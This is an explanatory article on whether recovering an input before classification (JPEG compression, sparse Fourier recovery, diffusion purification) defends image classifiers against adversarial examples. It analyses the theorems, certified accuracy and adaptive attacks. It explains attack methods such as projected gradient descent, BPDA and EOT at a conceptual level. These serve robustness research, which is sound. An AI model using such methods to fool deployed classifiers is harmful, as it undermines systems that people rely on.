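# Does recovering an approximate input before classification defeat adversarial attacks? Approximate recovery and certified robustness

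## What does it mean to recover an input before classifying it?

A recovery defence protects a machine-learning classifier against inputs that someone has altered to fool it. It first estimates the original input, then classifies that estimate instead of the altered input. Most of the work concerns images, and the methods range from ordinary JPEG compression to diffusion models, which are also used to generate images. A few of these defences come with a proof that the estimate is close to the original, but closeness alone doesn't guarantee that the classifier will give both the same label.

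Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), where they attacked GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They shifted the pixel values in a picture of a panda up or down by .007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3 percent. A human viewer cannot tell the two pictures apart. The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* reprints them with these figures.

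Goodfellow and colleagues argue that tiny changes to an input can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose that the score for a class is a weighted sum of the input values. An attacker who raises each value with a positive weight by ε and lowers each value with a negative weight by ε increases the score by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so at ε = .007 the score rises by roughly 1,000m. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable for the same reason.

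### How much the attacker may change

A claim of robustness needs a limit on how much the attacker can change the input, because no classifier can resist an attacker who replaces a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon. If x is the clean input and e is the change, the attacker submits x + e. An L0 budget limits the number of nonzero coordinates of e, an L2 budget limits its Euclidean length, and an L-infinity budget limits the largest absolute value of its coordinates. For e = (0, 3, 0, −4), these measures are 2, 5 and 4, respectively.

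A defence built for a budget in one measure gives no guarantee under another. The panda attack changes nearly every value in the image, so it is enormous by the L0 count but tiny in the L-infinity measure. A sticker on a road sign changes only a few pixels, but the attacker can change each one as much as they like. *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) uses an L0 budget partly because it fits physical attacks like this, such as printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition.

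The budget is one part of what security researchers call a threat model, which describes the changes an attacker can make and what the attacker knows. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) also include the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any wrong label or a particular one. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may still keep a secret that is easy to replace and impossible to extract, such as random numbers drawn fresh for each input. Carlini and colleagues concede that such budgets match real attackers poorly, but use them because a system that fails under a small, well-defined budget will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.

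### How the attacker finds the change

Most attacks on image classifiers change the input to raise the loss, a number that is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, which the attacker leaves unchanged. Starting from a point inside the budget, the attacker computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel's value rises. The attacker takes a small step in the steepest direction, moves back to the nearest permitted point if the step has left the budget, and repeats the cycle. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) writes one cycle as x_new = Proj(x_old + α·g), where g is the steepest direction, α is the step size and Proj is the move back into the budget. Under an L-infinity budget, g is the sign of the gradient, plus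 or minus one for each value, and Proj clips every value to within ε of the original. This method is usually called projected gradient descent, or PGD, even though it raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues altered the panda with a single step of size ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes that method as built for speed and reports that many smaller steps, clipped to the same ε, give better results.

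### Recovery maps

A recovery map R rebuilds the input before a classifier f labels it. If x is the clean input and e is the attacker's change, the whole system computes f(R(x + e)). R is meant to output a target, usually x itself, though Bafna and colleagues aim for a compressed version of x and train f on compressed images to match. The residual is the reconstruction minus the target, and its size is the recovery error. It contains whatever remains of e plus any distortion R introduced. The classifier therefore receives the target plus a residual that the attacker can partly influence.

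Part of the appeal is that a designer can put such a step in front of a model of any architecture without retraining it, as *Fragile by Design* (2025) points out. The families of recovery map differ mostly in which property of clean images they rely on.

Compression and filtering rely on smoothness. They remove fine detail, which is meant to remove the attacker's change too. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested several such transformations on ImageNet. Two simple ones were rounding pixel values to 3 bits and saving the image as a JPEG at quality 75. Total variation minimization keeps a random selection of pixels and fits the simplest image that agrees with them. Image quilting rebuilds the image from small patches, drawn from a bank of a million cut from clean photographs.

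Sparse recovery, like JPEG compression, relies on natural images having few large coefficients in a frequency basis. The sparse Fourier defence of Bafna and colleagues also assumes a limit on the number of corrupted pixels.

Matrix completion, which the defence ME-Net uses, treats the image as a table of numbers whose rows depend heavily on one another, and fills in missing entries from the rest. A related method, Robust PCA, recovers such tables when some entries are corrupt, but Bafna and colleagues note that it relies on assumptions about how the errors are distributed, which an attacker's changes may not satisfy.

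Projection onto a generative model replaces hand-written assumptions with learned ones. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) describes a version in which the defender searches for the image generator's output closest to the submitted image and passes that output to the classifier. If the generator can produce only clean-looking images, the classifier receives no others. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) lists autoencoders and other generative networks that researchers have used for the same purpose.

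Diffusion purification is the current form of that idea. The defender adds random noise to the image, then uses a diffusion model to remove it. According to *NADD* (2026), existing methods often compromise by keeping the noise low to avoid spoiling clean images, which weakens protection against strong attacks.

### Static and adaptive attacks

The result of testing a recovery defence depends on which system the attacker targets. In a static attack, the attacker computes the perturbation e against the classifier f alone, and the tester passes x + e through the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the recovery step R and computes e against the whole system f(R(·)).

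Guo and colleagues first ran static tests, in which the attacker had the network's architecture and parameters but did not know that the input would be transformed. Without a defence, their four attacks succeeded nearly every time. Averaging the network's predictions over 30 random crops of each image restored accuracy to 40 to 60 percent, and total variation minimization and quilting restored it to 30 to 40 percent, compared with 76 percent on clean images. When they retrained the network on quilted images and tested it on the same attacked pictures, the defence stopped 80 to 90 percent of the attacks. They thought that an informed attacker would also struggle, because their two best transformations are random and hard to differentiate, which leaves the attacker without a usable gradient. They left attacks designed against their defence to future work.

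Within months, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked the complete system and brought its accuracy to 0 percent. They substituted a simple function for the step that lacked a gradient (backward pass differentiable approximation, BPDA) and averaged over the randomness (expectation over transformation, EOT). In the same study, adversarial training, which has no recovery step and trains the classifier on attacked images with their correct labels, kept 47 percent accuracy. The gap is wide, though the comparison is loose because the 47 percent figure comes from the smaller CIFAR-10 images and a different attack budget.

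Weak evaluations continued after 2017, even among those labelled "adaptive". Tramèr and colleagues report that by 2020 nearly all newly published defences came with some adaptive evaluation. They picked thirteen from leading conferences, including the sparse Fourier defence and ME-Net, and circumvented all of them, often with simpler attacks than the original evaluations had used.

Carlini and colleagues say that surviving non-adaptive attacks is necessary but not sufficient, and they put very little weight on it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise asks for defenses to be tested against strong adaptive attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It lists adversarial training, certified techniques such as randomized smoothing, and formal verification as the most promising directions, but does not list recovery on its own.

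### Three kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the system classifies correctly. R can lower it because R changes clean images too, and a map that removes the attacker's change may also remove useful detail. A network trained on ordinary images lost a good part of its clean accuracy when Guo and colleagues added quilting to it.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs still classified correctly under a given attack, and the number means little unless the attack is named. A defender wants to know the worst-case accuracy, which is the share of inputs for which no permitted change produces a wrong label. This usually can't be computed exactly, because there are too many permitted changes to check. Accuracy under a particular attack gives only an upper bound, because a better attack may succeed on images where that one failed.

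Certified accuracy is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. A certificate is a proof, for one input, that no change allowed by the threat model alters the predicted label, and certified accuracy counts the inputs that are both correctly classified and certified. In an invented example with 1,000 test images, a system classifies 900 correctly without an attack and 600 correctly under the best attack so far, and 350 are both correct and certified. The worst-case accuracy then lies between 35 and 60 percent, and only a better attack or a better proof can narrow the range. Some certificates hold only with a stated probability, in which case the lower bound does too. NIST notes that randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, typically certifies only a subset of the test samples.

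Heavy random testing can also miss a fault that an attacker could find by searching for it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the fault.

### Closeness, known attacks and the label

Writing on recovery defences often conflates three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the reconstruction is close to the clean input, or to its compressed version, meaning that the recovery error is at most some number δ for every permitted e. A theorem about R can establish this without mentioning the classifier. The second is that known attacks stop working after reconstruction. This needs an experiment, and the result holds only for the attacks tested. The third, which a certificate proves, is that no permitted change alters the label, so f(R(x + e)) equals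 f(R(x)) for every e in the budget.

Bafna and colleagues distinguish more clearly than most between recovering a close input, improving accuracy and guaranteeing the label. They prove that the recovered input is close to the original for every attack within their L0 budget, then test their expectation that closeness "should intuitively improve network accuracy". In one experiment, changes to 30 pixels cut accuracy from 88.5 to 24.8 percent, and recovery brought it back to 83.1. In another, the attacker chose its own budget and cut accuracy from 87.8 percent to zero, and recovery brought it back to 85.7. These results are impressive, but the attacks were existing ones, not designed against the defence. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that some misclassified images may remain within the recovery error of the target, and they offer no certificate for the label.

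One of these claims can hold when another fails. Known attacks can fail even when the reconstruction is not close to the original. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that purification rarely reverses a change and more often smooths it into a consistent direction. The label can also be stable without any recovery. If R turns every input into the same grey square, no attacker can change the label and every input has a valid certificate, but the system is useless. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the inputs that are also classified correctly.

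A reconstruction can lie within δ of its target and still get a different label from f. This case matters most for the theorems. The label is stable if f gives the same label to every point within δ of the target, but a theorem about R alone cannot establish that.

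## What does a sparse-recovery theorem prove?

The closeness theorem behind the sparse Fourier defence holds no matter how much the attacker changes each corrupted pixel, but only if the image size, the number of corrupted pixels and the amount of compression together satisfy a condition. Bafna and colleagues ran most of their experiments on small images that do not meet this condition, even when the attacker changes a single pixel.

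### What the defence has to work out

An image with n pixels is a list x of n numbers. A transform F, such as the discrete cosine transform behind JPEG, converts x into n coefficients, each giving the strength of one wave pattern in the image. Low-frequency patterns represent broad shading, and high-frequency patterns represent fine texture. The inverse transform F⁻¹ turns the coefficients back into pixels. These transforms preserve Euclidean length, written ‖·‖, so the distance between two images equals the distance between their lists of coefficients.

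Natural images are approximately sparse in such a basis, meaning that k of the coefficients are large and the rest are small. The k largest form the head and the others form the tail. Setting the tail to zero and applying F⁻¹ gives the compressed image, which the defence tries to recover. The attacker adds a vector e with at most t nonzero entries of any size, and the defence receives y = x + e.

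The defence must find both the coefficients and e, which makes 2n unknowns, but y gives only n equations. A system with more unknowns than equations normally has infinitely many solutions. Compressive sensing is the branch of signal processing that solves such systems when the true solution is sparse. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026) explain in *Compressive Sensing* that finding the sparsest solution directly is NP-hard in general, intuitively because it means trying every possible set of nonzero positions. Practical methods avoid this search to save computation, so a theorem is needed to show that they still find the correct solution.

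### Iterative hard thresholding

Bafna and colleagues use a method called iterative hard thresholding. It keeps one guess for the coefficients and one for the corruption, and improves both in turn:

1. Set both guesses to zero.
2. Subtract the current guess of e from y and apply F. Keep the k largest coefficients and set the others to zero. This is the new guess for the coefficients.
3. Convert the old guess for the coefficients into pixels and subtract it from y. Keep the t largest entries of what remains and set the others to zero. This is the new guess for e.
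4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, then apply F⁻¹ to the final coefficients to get the reconstruction.

Steps 2 and 3 both start from the guesses of the previous round, so neither waits for the other.

A four-pixel example can be worked by hand. Here F is the Hadamard transform, which the theorem covers and whose entries at this size are all plus or minus ½. Its first coefficient is half the sum of the pixels. The original image x = (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) has coefficients (2, 0.2, 0, 0). With k = 1, the head is the single coefficient 2, which corresponds to the flat image (1, 1, 1, 1), and the tail has length 0.2. The attacker adds 3 to the third pixel, so t = 1 and y = (1.1, 0.9, 4.1, 0.9).

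Both guesses start at zero, so the first round computes each new guess from the whole input. The pixels sum to 7, which gives a coefficient of 3.5, and the largest pixel gives a corruption of 4.1. Both are too big. In the second round, subtracting 4.1 from the third pixel leaves (1.1, 0.9, 0, 0.9), which gives a coefficient of 1.45. The old coefficient of 3.5 puts 1.75 in every pixel, and subtracting that from y leaves 2.35 in the third pixel, which is the new corruption. Both guesses are now too small, and the next round makes them too big again, but by less.

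| Round | Coefficient | Corruption of the third pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 1.45 | 2.35 |
| 3 | 2.325 | 3.375 |
| 4 | 1.8125 | 2.9375 |
| Limit | 1.933 | 3.133 |
| Correct value | 2 | 3 |

The distance to the limit shrinks by a factor of four every two rounds. The limit misses the correct coefficient by 0.067, a third of the tail's length. This error arises because the third pixel was 0.1 brighter than the flat image before the attack, and the algorithm removes that real detail along with the attacker's change. If the original had been perfectly flat, the algorithm would have converged to the correct coefficient.

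### The theorem

Theorem 2.2 of Bafna and colleagues generalises what happened in the example. It assumes that no entry of F is larger than a constant times 1/√n, so that every wave pattern spreads over the whole image, and that the product kt is at most a small fraction of n. Then, after enough rounds,

‖recovered coefficients − head‖ ≤ C · √(kt/n) · ‖tail‖,

where C is a constant. For the four-pixel image √(kt/n) is ½, so the bound is 0.1 times C, and the actual error was 0.067.

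The bound does not depend on the size of e. In the limit, an attacker gains nothing by setting a pixel to a million instead of 4, although the algorithm may take more rounds to converge. The remaining error depends on the tail of the clean image. If the image is exactly k-sparse, it has no tail, and recovery is exact in the limit.

The bound limits how far the reconstruction can be from the compressed image, but the reconstruction is farther from the full original x. Any reconstruction with only k coefficients lies at least ‖tail‖ away from x, because keeping the k largest coefficients of x gives the best such approximation. In the example, the reconstruction is 0.067 from the flat compressed image but 0.21 from x. Compression discards the tail deliberately, and training the classifier on compressed images keeps this loss from adding to the recovery error.

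### Why the theorem holds

The proof stacks the two unknowns, the head and then e, into one vector z. Then y = Az + F⁻¹(tail), where the matrix A = [F⁻¹, I] converts the head to pixels and adds e. The proof treats the tail as a small measurement error.

To recover z, the defender needs different sparse vectors to produce clearly different images. The restricted isometry property makes this precise. As Chou and colleagues define it, a matrix A has the property of order s with constant δ if

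(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Az‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most s nonzero entries. A matrix that turns 2n numbers into n cannot preserve all lengths, but it can nearly preserve the lengths of sparse vectors. Bafna and colleagues state the property for lengths instead of squared lengths. Their proof requires a constant of 0.1 for vectors with up to 3k coefficients and 3t pixels, so ‖Az‖² must lie between 0.81 and 1.21 times ‖z‖². The factor of 3 is there because the old guess, the new guess and the true answer may each have k different coefficients and t different pixels.

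Whether A has the property depends on how far a few wave patterns can pile up on a few pixels. For a list of coefficients u and a pixel change v,

‖F⁻¹u + v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + 2⟨F⁻¹u, v⟩,

where the last term multiplies the two images pixel by pixel and adds the results. If the waves in u could concentrate on the pixels in v, the two could cancel and the defence would see almost nothing. An uncertainty principle rules this out: an image made of few waves has to spread over many pixels. If no entry of F exceeds 1/√n, an image made from 3k coefficients has no pixel larger than √(3k/n)·‖u‖. The part of it that falls on any 3t pixels therefore has length at most μ‖u‖, with μ = √(9kt/n). The squared length of Az then stays between 1 − μ and 1 + μ times that of z, so the property holds whenever μ is at most 0.19.

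Convergence also depends on this overlap. An error in the guess for e affects the next guess for the coefficients only to the extent that waves and pixels overlap, and an error in the coefficients affects the next guess for e in the same way. When the overlap is small, each round shrinks the combined error by a constant factor until it is at most four times the length of the tail.

The last step of the proof sharpens this result for the coefficients. By then, the estimate of e is wrong in at most 2t pixels, and the error has length at most 4‖tail‖. Step 2 of the algorithm transforms this error, which spreads thinly over all n coefficients because it affects few pixels. The k coefficients that the algorithm keeps therefore receive only a fraction of about √(kt/n) of its length.

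This step assumes that the algorithm keeps the right k coefficients, but if the k-th and (k+1)-th largest are almost equal, a tiny leftover error can swap them. The result is then just as good a compression of x as the target, but it differs from the target by about the size of the swapped coefficients. In that case, only the weaker bound of 4‖tail‖ holds.

### The condition on a 28 by 28 image

Most of the experiments use MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Images in both are 28 by 28 pixels, so n = 784, and the MNIST setting keeps k = 40 coefficients. Bafna and colleagues do not report whether these values satisfy the condition in their proof. The calculations below are not theirs and use only the definitions above.

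Suppose the attacker changes one pixel (t = 1). The squares of that pixel's 784 coefficients add up to 1, so the 120 largest account for at least 120/784 of the total. An image made from those 3k = 120 coefficients can therefore overlap the pixel by at least √(120/784) ≈ 0.39. The proof allows at most 0.19, so the condition fails for one pixel. It also fails for every larger t, because increasing t only adds vectors to check.

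The proof holds if √(9kt/n) ≤ 0.19, which requires an image of at least 9kt/0.0361 pixels. A realistic value for t is 15, which Tramèr and colleagues cite as the number of pixels a strong L0 attack changes on an undefended MNIST classifier. With k = 40 and t = 15, n has to be about 150,000, or 387 by 387 pixels, if the transform's entries have size 1/√n, as in the Fourier transform. The entries of a two-dimensional cosine transform can reach 2/√n, which raises the requirement to about 600,000. At n = 784, even the Fourier version covers only products kt of 3 or less, such as three coefficients and one changed pixel.

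Larger images don't help much if the number of coefficients kept grows with them. One pixel violates the condition whenever 3k/n exceeds 0.0361, that is, when the defence keeps more than about 1.2 percent of the coefficients. The MNIST setting keeps 5 percent, which would violate the condition for an image of any size.

Some of this gap comes from a cautious proof. Chou and colleagues report that for another algorithm, basis pursuit, a constant of order 2s below 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 is enough under the usual squared definition, and that this threshold is the best possible. They also note that proofs for fixed matrices are weaker than for random ones, and A = [F⁻¹, I] is fixed. A conference reviewer praised Bafna and colleagues for showing that such a matrix has the property at all.

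But a better proof could not close the gap at 15 pixels, because no algorithm can always recover the input there. Two different signals can produce the same corrupted measurement, a problem that Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues (2025) study in *Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements*. In the four-pixel setting, the input y = (−1, 1, 1, 1) could be the flat image (1, 1, 1, 1) with its first pixel changed, or (−1, 1, −1, 1) with its third pixel changed. Both originals have a single nonzero coefficient and both attacks change a single pixel, so no algorithm can tell from y which original is right.

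The same thing happens at 28 by 28. An image that is zero except for one row of equal values has 28 nonzero pixels and at most 28 nonzero cosine-transform coefficients. We can split those coefficients into two groups of 14, then build one image from the first group and another from the second group with its signs reversed. The difference between the two images is the original row. Changing the left half of that row in one image and the right half in the other, 14 pixels each, can therefore make them identical. Both images were exactly sparse before the changes, but no method can recover both perfectly from the same input. With k = 40 and t = 15, a theorem of this form therefore cannot be true for every image.

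For very small attacks, the problem does have a single answer. Two explanations of the same y differ by an image with at most 2k nonzero Fourier coefficients and 2t nonzero pixels. The uncertainty principle requires the product of those two numbers to be at least n. With k = 40 and n = 784, there can be no second explanation if the attack changes at most four pixels. Theorem 2.2 does not cover these cases either, and iterative hard thresholding may not find the answer even when it is unique.

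The algorithm may still work on MNIST, because the condition is sufficient for recovery, not necessary, and it has to cover the worst image and the worst attack. The worked example violates it badly, since three of the four coefficients overlap a pixel by √¾ = 0.87, yet the algorithm came within 0.067 of its target. Typical digits may be much easier than the ambiguous images above. But once the condition fails, the evidence that recovery works on a particular dataset is experimental. It is also usually not possible to confirm that a matrix satisfies the condition. Halder and colleagues note that conditions of this kind are widely reported to be NP-hard to verify. The MNIST check was easy only because a single violation is enough to show that the condition fails.

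### What the experiments found

Bafna and colleagues tested two L0 attacks on the small images. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) uses the network's derivatives to find and change the pixels with the most influence on the label. After JSMA made 30-pixel changes to Fashion-MNIST images, recovery brought accuracy back to 83.1 percent. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack starts with every pixel free to change and gradually freezes the ones that matter least, until only a small set remains. It reduced accuracy to zero on both datasets, and recovery raised it to 72.8 percent on MNIST and 85.7 percent on Fashion-MNIST.

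Iterative hard thresholding needs a value for t, and in the Carlini-Wagner tests Bafna and colleagues set it to the number of pixels that the attack had changed. In practice a defender doesn't know this number and has to guess. If t is too low, corrupted pixels stay in the image. In the four-pixel example, t = 0 leaves the coefficient at 3.5 instead of 2. If t is too high, the algorithm can also discard genuine pixels.

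One reported result looks too high. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the paper claims more than 75 percent accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels, while earlier work had shown that changing 25 is enough to make people see a different digit. If an attacker can make people read a 3 as an 8, no defence can be expected to recover the 3. The high accuracy therefore suggests that the attacks were much weaker than the strongest possible with 55 changed pixels. They were static attacks, and the defence later failed against an adaptive one.

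For larger photographs, Bafna and colleagues tested a defense against the Adversarial Patch, a small image that an attacker places in a scene. They used a patchwise version of iterative hard thresholding, suited to corruption confined to one region, and tested it on 700 ImageNet images. Theorem 2.2 offers little support for this defense. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the sufficient condition allows kt to be at most about 200, so a patch larger than 14 by 14 pixels exceeds this limit even with a single coefficient. Knowing that the changed pixels form a block should make the problem easier, but the proof doesn't use that information.

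The reviewer who liked the use of the fixed matrix also pointed to large artefacts in the recovered patch images and suspected that an attacker could exploit them. The reviewer read the theorem as showing approximate recovery of the large Fourier coefficients, which does not imply a defence. In the abstract of the conference version, Bafna and colleagues claim to defend against "worst-case" L0 adversaries, but in the abstract of the December 2018 preprint they write "well known" L0 adversaries. "Well known" fits the experiments, while "worst-case" fits the theorem where it applies, though the theorem guarantees the accuracy of the reconstruction rather than the label.

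### Small changes to every pixel

An L0 budget suits sparse recovery because the corruption is sparse. Under an L2 or L-infinity budget, the attacker can change every pixel slightly, leaving no clean pixels to rely on. *Compressive Recovery Defense* (Dhaliwal and Hambrook, 2020) extends the approach to all three budgets. For L0 and L2 attacks, it uses basis pursuit, which replaces the count of nonzero coefficients with the sum of their absolute values. This makes the search a convex problem that can be solved in polynomial time. For L-infinity attacks, it uses a related method, the Dantzig selector, with a new constraint.

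Their guarantees hold for any noise within the budget, regardless of which attack produced it. They also report experiments in which the defence is effective against state-of-the-art attacks of all three kinds. Like Theorem 2.2, the guarantees cover only the reconstruction.

A guarantee for L2 noise is also weaker than one for L0 noise. Chou and colleagues give the standard form for basis pursuit: the recovery error is at most a constant times the tail plus a constant times η, where η is the maximum length of the noise. The second term has no counterpart in Theorem 2.2. For a transform that preserves length, a bound of this kind is easy to get. Basis pursuit returns an image within η of y, and the clean image is also within η of y, so the two are at most 2η apart. This bound doesn't show that recovery reduces the error, because y was already within η of the clean image.

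Any further benefit from recovery depends on the direction of the noise. Random noise spreads evenly over all the coefficients, so keeping 40 of 784 removes about 95 percent of its energy. An attacker can instead put the whole change into the 40 coefficients that the defence keeps. Recovery then removes none of it, and the bound has to allow for this case.

This also explains a remark by Bafna and colleagues that good recovery is impossible under L-infinity noise, which at first seems to contradict Dhaliwal and Hambrook. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker brightens every pixel of a 28 by 28 image by 0.1. Each pixel changes only slightly, but the Euclidean length of the whole change is √784 × 0.1 = 2.8, almost three times that of turning one black pixel white. The change affects only the coefficient for average brightness, so the brighter image is just as sparse as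 the original and could also be a clean photograph. A recovery map must give the same output whether the clean image was the darker one or the brighter one. These two images are 2.8 apart, so the output is at least 1.4 from one of them.

Uniform brightening would fool few classifiers, but the same argument applies to any faint pattern made of a few broad waves. The two results are compatible because they use different standards. Dhaliwal and Hambrook prove that the error is bounded, and any such bound must grow with the noise, up to the order of √n times the change per pixel. Bafna and colleagues have in mind the stronger result they proved for L0 attacks, where the bound does not depend on the size of the attacker's change.

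## Why can a nearly correct reconstruction still be misclassified?

A reconstruction can lie close to its target and still get the wrong label if the target lies even closer to the classifier's decision boundary. To guarantee the label, a defender has to know how far an attacker can push the reconstruction from the target and how far the target is from the boundary. A recovery theorem bounds only the first distance.

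### The missing step

Let z be the target, which in the sparse Fourier defence is the compressed image. Let δ be the largest recovery error over all permitted changes e, and let r be the robust radius of f at z, the largest distance around z within which the label stays the same. If δ < r, every reconstruction the attacker can cause gets the same label as z. This includes R(x), because e = 0 is permitted, so f(R(x + e)) = f(R(x)) for every permitted e. An upper bound on δ that is smaller than a lower bound on r therefore certifies that no permitted change alters the label.

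Finding r exactly usually takes too much computation, but a lower bound is enough. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) derives one from the network's margin and Lipschitz constant. A network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. The margin M is the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest of the others. The network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the list of logits by more than L × d, with both distances Euclidean. The margin closes fastest when the correct class's logit falls and the highest other logit rises by the same amount a. The list then moves by √2·a and the margin shrinks by 2a, which is √2 times as much. The label therefore cannot change until the input has moved by at least M / (√2·L).

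Suppose that the margin is 2 and L is 10. The robust radius is then at least 2 / 14.1 ≈ 0.14. If the recovery error is at most 0.1, the label cannot change. If the recovery theorem only bounds the error by 0.5, the margin could shrink by up to 7.1, more than three times its size, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the label. There still may be no successful attack. The true radius may be much larger than 0.14, and even if a point with the wrong label lies within 0.5 of the target, there may be no permitted change that makes R output it.

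The estimated radius is often much smaller than the true one. Tsuzuku and colleagues bound L by multiplying the constants of the layers, so ten layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 1,024, even if no input is stretched that much in every layer. For a network with ordinary training, their bound on L was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, and the guaranteed radius was roughly 80 times smaller than the changes the DeepFool attack needed.

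Bafna and colleagues calculate neither δ nor a robust radius for their networks.

### What the residual contains

Whether a residual of a given length changes the label depends on its direction, and so on where it came from. For plain compression, which keeps the k largest coefficients and discards the rest, the residual splits exactly into three parts. Let S be the set of coefficients that the map keeps for the clean image and S′ the set that it keeps for the attacked image, and let P_S x be the image that remains when only the coefficients in S survive. Then

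R(x + e) − x = −(x − P_S x) + P_S′ e + (P_S′ x − P_S x).

The term x − P_S x is the detail that compression discards. It depends only on the clean image, so the attacker cannot change it. However, an attacker can choose images whose labels depend on that detail. If the classifier was trained on compressed images and the target is P_S x, the recovery error no longer includes this term.

The term P_S′ e is the part of the attacker's change that passes through, and the attacker steers it directly.

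The last term, P_S′ x − P_S x, is the part of the image that the map adds or removes when it selects different coefficients. The attacker influences this term indirectly, by changing which coefficients the map selects, and a small change to the input can have a large effect. Take an image with coefficients (2, 1, 0.9, 0) and k = 2, so that the target is (2, 1, 0, 0). If an attacker lowers the second coefficient by 0.06 and raises the third by 0.06, the third becomes larger than the second, and the map returns (2, 0, 0.96, 0). The attacker's change has length 0.085, but the recovery error is 1.39, about 16 times as much. Nearly all of that error comes from the map dropping the image's second coefficient and keeping its third.

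Iterative hard thresholding can also subtract real detail as if it were corruption, as it did in the four-pixel example, and an attacker who chooses the pixels has some control over which detail is lost. Generative models can add structure of their own. In *NADD*'s example, data cluster around 1 and −1, and purification can move a point from the cluster at 1 to the one at −1. This "purification error" can occur without an attacker, and more noise makes it more common. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, purified images end up farther from the clean image than the attacked ones were, so most of their residual must come from the model.

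### A linear classifier behind a projection

The part of the perturbation that passes through recovery is easiest to study with a linear classifier, whose score is the weighted sum w·x. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) considers an exactly sparse image x to which an attacker adds a perturbation e. Before classification, the defense keeps only the K largest coefficients of the attacked image. If the attack does not alter which coefficients are largest, the result is x + Pe, where P is the projection onto the kept coefficients. The score then changes by w·Pe = e·Pw, so the attacker effectively faces a classifier with weights Pw and should target those weights instead of w.

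An attack can't change which coefficients are kept if the smallest of them is large enough. For an L-infinity budget ε, Marzi and colleagues show that exceeding 2ε times the largest sum of absolute values in any one basis pattern is enough. That sum is 28 for the flat cosine pattern on a 28 by 28 image. With pixel values from −1 to 1 and ε = 0.25, each kept coefficient would have to exceed 14 to meet this condition, and an image of this size can have at most three such coefficients. Marzi and colleagues instead use wavelets, whose patterns cover only small regions and have smaller sums. They report that their digit images approximately satisfy the condition when the map keeps 1 to 5 percent of the coefficients.

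Their analysis covers L-infinity attackers, but the formula e·Pw holds for any change that doesn't alter which coefficients are kept, so it also applies to L2 attackers. Without the defence, the best change of length η points along w and shifts the score by η‖w‖. With the defence, the best change points along Pw and shifts it by η‖Pw‖. A static attacker still aims along w, which shifts the score by η‖Pw‖²/‖w‖. The defence's effect therefore depends on how much of w's energy (its squared length) lies in the kept coefficients.

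| Share of the energy of w in the kept coefficients | Shift from a static L2 attack, compared with no defence | Shift from an adaptive L2 attack, compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1% (typical of random weights, with 40 of 784 coefficients kept) | 5.1% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 71% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

With random weights, the defence looks more than four times better under a static attack than under an adaptive one. The defence has no effect in the bottom row because the attacker's change lies entirely in the kept coefficients.

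Training on compressed images pushes a classifier towards the bottom row. A linear classifier trained by gradient descent from zero weights builds its weights by adding and subtracting multiples of the training images. If every training image uses the same 40 coefficients, the weights use only those 40. The defence of Bafna and colleagues picks the largest coefficients separately for each image, so the weights can spread over more than 40 coefficients, and the projection for any one image removes some of those coefficients. Even so, training on compressed images concentrates the classifier's sensitivity in the coefficients where the attacker's change survives.

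Marzi and colleagues reach a more hopeful result for L-infinity attacks. They model the weights as random and prove that the map reduces the effect of a static attack by a factor of about K/N, where N is the number of pixels. For an adaptive attack, the reduction is weaker by a factor that grows slowly with N, provided the basis patterns are localised. They also tested a linear classifier that distinguishes 3s from 7s. An attack with ε = 0.25 cut its accuracy from 98.2 percent to zero. When they kept 2 percent of the wavelet coefficients, accuracy was 97.3 percent under the static attack and 94.6 percent under the adaptive one.

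This is good evidence that sparsity can help against an informed attacker, at least on an easy task. But Marzi and colleagues retrained their classifier on sparse images, and the random-weight model does not describe such a classifier. If all the weights lie in the kept coefficients, Pw equals w and the map does nothing against an L-infinity attack either. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the new weights, and the experiment does not separate their effect from the map's.

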